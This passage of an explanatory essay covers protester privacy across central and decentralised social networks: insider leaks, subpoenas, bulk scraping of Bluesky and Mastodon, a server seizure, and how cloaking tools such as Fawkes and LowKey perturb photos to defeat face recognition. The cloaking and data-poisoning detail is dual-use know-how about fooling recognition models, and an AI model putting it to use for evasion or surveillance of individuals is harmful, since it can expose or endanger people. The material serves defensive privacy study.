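Supporters of decentralisation have a better argument about information that users never post. Ahmad Abouammo, an employee at Twitter's San Francisco office, gave a Saudi official confidential information about dissidents on the site in return for $300,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *High court sides with ex-Twitter employee who gave Saudi Arabia secrets* (2026).

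The US Justice Department said more than 6,000 accounts were affected. Saudi law enforcement had submitted emergency requests to Twitter for the details of at least 30 of them, according to SAN's *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*. Insiders therefore gave the Saudi government a second way to get data it was also seeking through official channels.

Abouammo was convicted in 2022 and sentenced to more than three years in prison. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court overturned only his conviction for obstructing the investigation, because prosecutors had tried him for it in the wrong state (Raymond, 2026, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*).

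Twitter kept everyone's records together, so a few insiders could look up dissidents wherever they lived. On Mastodon, a government would have to find out which server each dissident uses and gain access to each server separately. Dissidents can also choose a server in a country whose courts are unlikely to help their government. Each server's administrators set its rules and can cut off all communication with another server, such as one whose users harass their own.

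Bluesky's supporters put more emphasis on users' freedom to leave. *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026), which describes a science platform built on the AT Protocol, argues that if Bluesky became an adversary, users could move their data to new hosts and continue on a copy of the app. But moving would not erase the information the company already has about them.

By late 2024, only 10,000 of the Bluesky network's 25 million users were on hosts other than Bluesky's own, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Bluesky (2026) has since counted thousands of independent data servers but says it is still the largest host.

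A government therefore still has one obvious company to approach. Bluesky received 1,470 legal requests in 2025, up from 238 in 2024, according to Global Dating Insights' *Bluesky publishes first transparency report for 2025*. Its user base grew by only about 60 percent.

In November 2026 four people who had anonymously criticised immigration enforcement sued over US grand jury subpoenas seeking their identities. Prosecutors had sent the subpoenas to Bluesky, X and Meta. In ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers link 35 subpoenas to the same investigation and suggest the true number is much higher.

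A volunteer who runs a server from home may have no lawyer to consult about a subpoena, while a large company can at least afford to resist one. Trujillo (2026) reports in *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies* that ICE sent nearly 500 administrative subpoenas, which need no judge's approval, to Meta, Google and Twitter between 2018 and 2020. ICE has withdrawn some subpoenas after users challenged them in court or companies objected.

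### Open feeds and bulk copying

On 26 November 2024, Daniel van Strien of the AI company Hugging Face published a dataset of one million posts from Bluesky's firehose. He intended it for machine-learning research, according to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face*. The dataset showed who had written each post and when. After hundreds of angry replies, he removed it the next day and apologised for violating "principles of transparency and consent".

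Other people then published larger collections, some to taunt those who had complained, according to 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now*. The largest held 298 million posts. Bluesky's later figures imply that users had written about 900 million posts by the end of 2024, so this collection was equivalent to about a third of them.

People can collect Bluesky posts without breaking into anything. Kleppmann and colleagues invite researchers to use the content as a dataset, and mention that a company could easily index the whole network to study opinions about brands. A police contractor could index it too. Bluesky's firehose was still open to the public in 2026, according to *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026).

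Collecting every post is also cheap. In July 2024, when Bluesky had 6 million users, one server costing $153 a month could keep a live copy of all their posts. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of users, copying the posts of 41 million users would cost a little over $1,000 a month. Storing pictures and analysing the posts would cost extra.

A complete set of someone's posts helps investigators trace an author by writing style, and can also supply a gallery of photos for facial recognition. *Graffiti* (2025), which proposes a different kind of network, notes that a search of Bluesky or Nostr for "anything by Alice" will always include every reply she has posted. The app Flashes already displays a grid of all the images a person has posted on Bluesky. This could also help someone collect pictures of that person's face from several angles.

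Bluesky would still add little to the largest scraped galleries. Its users made 235 million posts with photos, videos or other media in 2025. Clearview AI's gallery would add that many images about every three days at its estimated 2022 growth rate.

Mastodon has no single stream of posts, but a collector can get posts from many servers through one large server. *Fediverse Sharing* (2025) used mastodon.social for this purpose. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025) collected 219,577 posts by 44,840 people through the servers' public timelines. *AI and Mathematical Work on Mastodon* (2026) used the language model GPT-6 Astra to assess profiles and annotate posts. It published only aggregate results, but police could use the same method to profile individuals. These studies show how easy it is to collect posts, but they do not measure how often police do so.

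*Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* argues that the problem comes from the public web in general, not from Bluesky's design. Clearview filled its gallery partly from central platforms that objected to scraping, which supports this view. But a central platform can at least close an official feed to a surveillance company, as Instagram, Facebook and Twitter did with Geofeedia. If a Bluesky relay refused to serve such a company, the company could still collect the same posts from the data servers.

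In March 2025 Bluesky proposed a setting that would let users state whether others may reuse their posts for generative AI, bulk datasets, public archives or bridges to other networks. The categories do not include face recognition. The setting would not be legally enforceable, according to *ATmosphere Report* (2025), so it would have the same weakness as the instructions that website owners give to crawlers.

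The technology writer Molly White supports the proposal but warns that it depends on scrapers choosing to respect it. Some researchers do respect such signals. *Fedivertex* (2025), for example, left out Mastodon users who had put the hashtag #NOBOT in their profiles, but a security service is unlikely to do the same.

### The FBI and Kolektiva

Kolektiva.social is a Mastodon server for anarchist groups. In mid-May 2023, FBI agents raided the home of one of its administrators and seized all the electronics there. The agents were investigating a local protest, and the server was not a target, according to Kolektiva. But they also took an unencrypted backup of the server's database, which the administrator had been using to fix a problem.

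EFF reports that the database included email addresses, scrambled passwords, posts and direct messages, as well as users' internet addresses from three days before the backup. It also held messages from people on other servers who had been in contact with Kolektiva's users, so using a different server did not protect them. Kolektiva did not tell its users about the seizure until 30 June, about six weeks later.

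The raid exposed thousands of users, perhaps as many as the Saudi operation at Twitter did. A small server puts fewer people at risk, but one raid can expose all of them. An account on an anarchist server also reveals more about someone's politics than an account on Twitter does.

EFF gives no example of the FBI using the database against other users, but it warns that US authorities can generally use lawfully seized data in unrelated investigations. It advises operators to store as little data as possible, and users to consider a temporary email address and tools such as Tor that hide their internet address. These steps limit what police can learn from a seized database, but they do not hide a face in a public photograph.

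### Why deletion may not reach every copy

If the woman deletes her march photograph on Mastodon, her server sends the others a request to delete their copies, but it cannot force them to. *The Fediverse never Forgets* argues that erasure is technically impossible to guarantee because a post may be copied many times on its way to its readers. A Mastodon user, maikel, complained that some servers never erase deleted posts, and a reply in the same discussion called deletion "best effort". The woman cannot make an old public post private, so deletion is her only option.

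On Bluesky, the firehose notifies subscribers when someone deletes a post. The App View can then remove the post, but another subscriber can ignore the notice and keep it. A hostile collector could use the notices to find posts that people regret.

Cryptographic signatures make a saved copy of a post stronger evidence against its author. Bluesky and Nostr use them so that readers can check that a post came from a particular account. Anyone who saves a post with its signature can still prove which account it came from after the author deletes it, whereas the author could dismiss a screenshot as a fake. On Nostr, police who find the secret key on someone's phone can also link that phone to every post signed with that key.

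Deletion still helps against people who start collecting posts later. A study of mathematical posts on Mastodon could not recover any that users had already deleted or restricted. But deleting an old photograph does little against someone who has been saving the firehose all along.

### Comparing the risks

The main alternative to a public network is an end-to-end encrypted group, such as one on Signal. Only the members' devices can decrypt the messages, so the company that carries them cannot read them.

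| Threat | Central platform | Decentralised public network | End-to-end encrypted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping | Common, but the platform can restrict access and sue | Easier where posts are available as an open feed | Outsiders cannot scrape it, but any member can copy a post |
| Legal demands | One company can identify many users, but can afford to object | Police must find the right operator, who may be abroad or have no lawyer | The company cannot supply messages, but may have account details |
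| Insiders | One employee may have access to everyone's data | Each administrator has access to one server's data | Staff cannot read messages, but an informer in the group can |
| Server seizure | Unlikely, since police can demand selected records | One raid can expose a whole server | The server holds no readable messages, but a seized phone may |
| Blocking | A government can block the whole service | Harder, because users can switch servers or relays | A government can block the app |

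Decentralisation helps most against insiders and blocking, provided users spread across different servers. If one Nostr relay drops a post, readers can get it from another. Bluesky's reliance on one company weakens this advantage. When an age-verification law took effect in Mississippi in August 2025, the company blocked access from the entire state and did not readmit adults until December.

A subpoena works just as well on a decentralised service once police have found the right operator. Moving from a large company to a volunteer's server increases the risk from a server seizure, and an open feed makes scraping easier. A protester who worries mainly about face search therefore gains nothing by moving from Instagram to Bluesky, and may be slightly worse off. An anonymous critic whose government has agents inside a large platform could gain much more by moving to a well-run server abroad.

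### Movements that need an audience

Encrypted groups are much safer for planning, but they become less private as they grow. The federal agent in Minnesota got a protester's selfie from a Signal group without breaking any encryption, because he was in the group. If each member had an independent 1 percent chance of being an informer, the chance of at least one informer would be about 10 percent in a group of 10 and 63 percent in a group of 100.

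A private group also cannot attract people who do not know it exists. The activist Quinn Rhodes describes might never have got involved if friends had shared their march photos only in a closed chat. People who film police violence usually want strangers and journalists to see it.

Mastodon's followers-only posts can reach more people than a small chat, but users must approve each new follower manually. Otherwise, anyone could follow them and read their older posts. The posts are also not encrypted, so an administrator of any server that receives them may be able to read them.

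Many organisers will need both kinds of channel, an encrypted group to plan a march and public posts to announce it. Whoever writes the public posts is still at risk, because the authorities may treat that person as an organiser, as they have in Russia.

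## Does it help to alter or withhold photographs?

Covering every face with a solid block before posting a picture stops anyone from running a face search on that copy. Cloaking, which changes a photograph too slightly for people to notice, is much less reliable, because police can search the picture again years later with better software. Neither measure protects someone whose face also appears in a stranger's unaltered picture. Withholding pictures altogether means losing protest images that document abuses and attract support.

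### How cloaking works

Cloaking moves a photograph's embedding away from the person's true one, so that software no longer matches the two. It usually works like this:

1. A neural network turns the original photograph into an embedding.
2. The software chooses where to move the embedding. It can aim for that of a different-looking person, or simply for a point far from the original.
3. It calculates how raising or lowering each colour value in the picture would shift the embedding, and changes every value slightly in the direction that helps.
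4. It repeats the calculation many times, keeping the total change below a limit meant to hide it from people.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, which introduced a free cloaking tool of that name, express the calculation as

$$\min_{\delta}\ \text{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\,\Phi(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to } |\delta|<\rho$$

Here x is the photograph, δ is the cloak, x<sub>T</sub> is a picture of someone else, Φ is the network that computes embeddings, and ρ is the limit on visible change.

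Tiny changes to a photograph are enough to cloak it because there are so many of them. A face crop of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 colour values, and if changing each one moves the embedding slightly in the same direction, the total movement is large. People who cloak their photographs do not know which network the police use, so the tool calculates the changes using public networks. The cloak works on other networks only if they respond to it in a similar way.

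People can cloak photographs, altering them to mislead facial recognition, either to poison a gallery of stored images or to evade a single search. To poison a gallery, they cloak their own profile pictures so that an ordinary image from a street camera does not match them. This does not work against a gallery of passport photographs. To evade a search, a photographer has to cloak everyone in the probe image, such as a picture of a march, so that their faces do not match ordinary photographs on file.

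### What Fawkes and LowKey claimed

Shan and colleagues designed Fawkes to corrupt the reference photos that facial recognition systems use to identify people. They reported that it protected users from recognition more than 95 percent of the time, and every time in tests on services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese provider Face++.

Those results did not hold up in a larger test. In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) presented a rival tool and compared the two. They cloaked the gallery photographs of 100 people and searched for those people with unaltered pictures. For the Amazon test, they also added a million pictures of strangers to the gallery. The table shows how often each service found the right person.

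| Gallery photographs | Amazon, first result | Amazon, first 50 results | Microsoft, first result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Cloaked with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Cloaked with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

Fawkes made almost no difference in the middle column, which matters most for police because they often work from a list of candidates. Cherepanova and colleagues point out that the commercial tests of Fawkes had used a gallery of only 50 images. Fawkes was also designed for a tracker that trains its software on each person's photographs, but most large systems compare embeddings from a ready-made network.

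### The photograph stays the same while the software improves

LowKey's success did not last either. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that no tool of this kind can protect people for long. Users have to choose a cloak before they post a picture, and it has to work against all the recognition software developed afterwards. Whoever collects the picture can wait for one program that defeats the cloak.

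Researchers tested cloaking, which alters photographs to hinder facial recognition, on pictures of 530 celebrities. Against one older network, it raised the error rate from 8 percent to between 55 and 77 percent. The researchers then ran the cloaking tools on other people's pictures and trained the network to recognise the results. After that, the network's error rate was no higher for people with cloaked photographs than for anyone else.

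Someone who collects altered photographs can also wait for a recognition model that the alterations don't fool. An April 2021 update of Fawkes failed against MagFace, a network published a month earlier and not trained on cloaked pictures. LowKey worked against MagFace, but not against a version of OpenAI's CLIP model adapted to faces.

Switching to a better cloak does not protect pictures that are already online. The updated Fawkes fooled one network every time when it covered all of a person's photographs. When half of them carried the original Fawkes cloak, the network's error rate dropped to 6 percent. A single unaltered picture online can undo much of the protection, and most people posted some before these tools existed. Cloaking may also attract attention, since a simple detector found 99.8 percent of cloaked pictures.

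Someone who walks past a live camera in a disguise has an advantage because the police have already chosen their software. But if the police save a protest video posted online, they can search it again whenever they get better software.

### Newer cloaks

Recent tools for altering photographs work better in some tests, but those tests often overstate how well the tools work. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, examined 13 methods published since 2021. None of those published after 2021 whose evaluation code they could read had been tested on faces rotated and cropped the way real systems rotate and crop them. Most researchers shrank the whole photograph or cropped it roughly, which left the protective alterations more intact than a real system would.

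One standard cloaking method protected 72 percent of photographs in the usual laboratory test but only 13.1 percent on Face++, a commercial service. When Parlayıcı and colleagues included rotation and cropping in calculating the cloak, as LowKey had done in 2021, protection on Face++ rose by 27 percentage points for one method and 43 for another. This makes cloaks work better against current products, but it does not stop anyone from using a better recognition network later.

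*AuraMask* (Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness: people dislike how cloaked pictures look. Its cloaks resemble Instagram filters, so the change is obvious but one users might have chosen anyway. The table shows how often three recognition networks still matched an altered photograph with its own original, which is the hardest case for a cloak. "Moon" is a black-and-white filter.

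| Alteration | ArcFace | VGGFace2 | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LowKey | 97.4% | 97.0% | 47.0% |
| Fawkes, strongest setting | 86.4% | 99.7% | 51.9% |
| Moon, calculated on ArcFace | 0.8% | 99.6% | 87.4% |
| Moon, calculated on ArcFace and VGGFace2 | 1.1% | 7.7% | 9.6% |

The 630 participants in one study found Moon more acceptable than either older tool, but they saw only the version calculated on the ArcFace network. That version barely works against the other networks. The stronger version can distort the nose or add ghostly shapes around a person.

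Two cloaked photographs can also match each other. Lagogiannis and colleagues found that protection was weaker when both pictures carried the same filter than when the filters differed. *Protego* (2025) gives each protected picture different features to prevent such matches. A search retrieved 71.68 percent of a person's pictures without cloaking, 18.09 percent with Protego's cloaking, and 78.52 percent when the cloaking left out the step that varies the features.

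*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) describes FaceCloak, a more convenient cloaking system. It takes one photograph, generates a few artificial pictures of the same person, and calculates a single mask that the person can add to any later photo. In searches with masked pictures, the closest match was the wrong person 85 to 88 percent of the time on average. The right person still appeared among the first five results in about a fifth of searches, and would presumably appear more often in a longer police list.

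Lagogiannis and colleagues accept that cloaks offer no guarantee, but defend them as a way for people with little power to gain time and make mass searches more expensive. That argument is reasonable for someone worried about a stalker who subscribes to a face-search service, although the commercial tests described here covered Amazon, Microsoft and Face++, not PimEyes or Clearview AI. A cloak that fails after two years might also outlast police interest in a minor offence, but it is a poor defence against a serious charge or a future government.

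### Covering, blurring and other simple measures

A solid block over the face removes the information that a search needs, so better software cannot recover it, whereas a light blur only spreads that information out. Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, showed this with pictures of number plates, partly to avoid identifying real people. Software read 35 percent of the characters on lightly blurred plates, and 88 percent after the researchers reversed the blur. With a heavier blur, the figure rose from 26 to 60 percent. Reducing each picture to a grid of 16 coloured blocks worked much better, as software read 24.6 percent of the characters and attempts at reversal did not raise that figure. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew which blurring software and settings had produced the picture, but police may have to guess these.

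Tests suggest that blurring a face does not reliably prevent recognition. In *Privacy Enhancement for Cloud-Based Few-Shot Learning* (2022), recognition software identified 68.12 percent of unaltered faces and 7.34 percent of lightly blurred ones. After another program cleaned up the blur, it identified 54.01 percent. Hao, Güera and colleagues found in *Robustness Analysis of Face Obscuration* (2019) that even a strong blur did not defeat all of their attacks. They describe filling the whole face with one colour as the extreme solution, but say people rarely use it because it looks unpleasant.

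Digital Rights Watch's *Posting protest photos?* (2023) recommends the blur tool in Signal for protest pictures. Blurring is convenient, but a solid block is safer. In video, the block has to cover the face in every frame. A tool that misses 1 percent of the frames in a ten-second clip leaves two or three clear pictures for police to search.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
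| Solid block over each face | Face search from that copy, and its use in a gallery | Clothing, tattoos, voices and other people's pictures |
| Light blur | Recognition by most people who see the picture | Recovery of the face by software |
| Removing location data | Reading the coordinates stored in the file | Location clues in the background, and any visible faces |
| Delaying publication | Use of the post to find people who are still at the scene | A face search afterwards |
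| Deleting old pictures | Copying by collectors who arrive later | Copies already made, and official photographs |

Removing location data can make footage harder to authenticate, which is why Global Voices advises people who film protests to record the time, date and place, with GPS on where possible. One solution is to publish a copy without the data and keep the original somewhere safe, not only on the photographer's phone, which police may seize.

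All these measures depend on other people. If 30 people post pictures of the same marcher, and each has a 95 percent chance of covering the marcher's face properly, the chance that all 30 succeed is 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 21 percent. One failure can expose the marcher even if the other 29 people succeed. A friend who uploads an old party photograph with the marcher's name can also add that face to a gallery.

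### What published images achieve

The strongest reason to publish is that a video can disprove an official account. In 2015 Feidin Santana filmed Michael Slager, a police officer in South Carolina, shooting Walter Scott, a Black man, in the back. Santana found a lawyer, contacted Scott's family, and released the video three days later, after Slager had filed a false report. Police arrested Slager the same day, and he later received a 20-year sentence. *I Shot a Video of Police Brutality During a Protest* (2020), a guide by the human rights group WITNESS, includes the case.

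Published images also let citizens identify police. The New York Times reported in 2020 that Christopher Howell, a protester in Portland, Oregon, was building a face-search tool from public pictures of officers, who had been covering their names. In Hong Kong, Colin Cheung had made a similar tool from online photographs. Police arrested him after he posted a video about it, and he abandoned the project. Andrew Maximov, a technologist from Belarus, published a video showing how software might identify masked riot police.

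A set of photographs of one city's police officers is small, so searching it should rarely produce false matches. With 1,000 officers and a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, there would be an average of one false match per 1,000 searches. But a home-made tool may be far less accurate, and a mistake can endanger someone. After a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017, people online wrongly identified a man in the videos as a neo-Nazi, published his details and threatened him.

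Governments also use this risk as a reason to hide officers' faces. *States Try to Unmask ICE Agents. Feds Are Fighting Back* (Park, 2026) reports that federal lawyers cited a face-recognition art project when they opposed state laws against immigration agents wearing masks. According to Wired, the project does not work as an identification tool.

### How to decide

The main argument for withholding a picture is that the people in it bear a risk they did not choose. Privacy International (2021) urges people to think carefully before posting other protesters' faces. The photographer may be at risk too. Ramsey Orta, who filmed the police killing of Eric Garner in New York in 2014, said that police harassed him after he shared the video and that his one regret was not releasing it anonymously.

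WITNESS advises people to ask first whether a video could expose them or the protesters in it to retaliation. If so, they can cover faces and tattoos, remove the location data, consult a lawyer or the family of the person filmed, or pass the video to a trusted journalist. WITNESS's *Field Notes* adds that a written description is sometimes enough. The New York Times used a written description for a video of a sexual assault in Cairo.

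When to release a video depends on what it can change. Waiting helped in Walter Scott's case because the officer, Michael Slager, gave a false account before the video came out. In Charlottesville, Brennan Gilmore filmed a man driving into a crowd of counter-protesters and killing Heather Heyer. He posted the video almost immediately because some media were calling it an accident. The video corrected the story, but people then published his personal details and threatened him.

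Most protest pictures do not show an abuse, so there is less reason to risk identifying the protesters in them. A picture without clear faces can still show that a march was large. When a picture does show an abuse, the photographer can usually cover the protesters' faces, leave the officers visible, and give the unaltered original to a lawyer.
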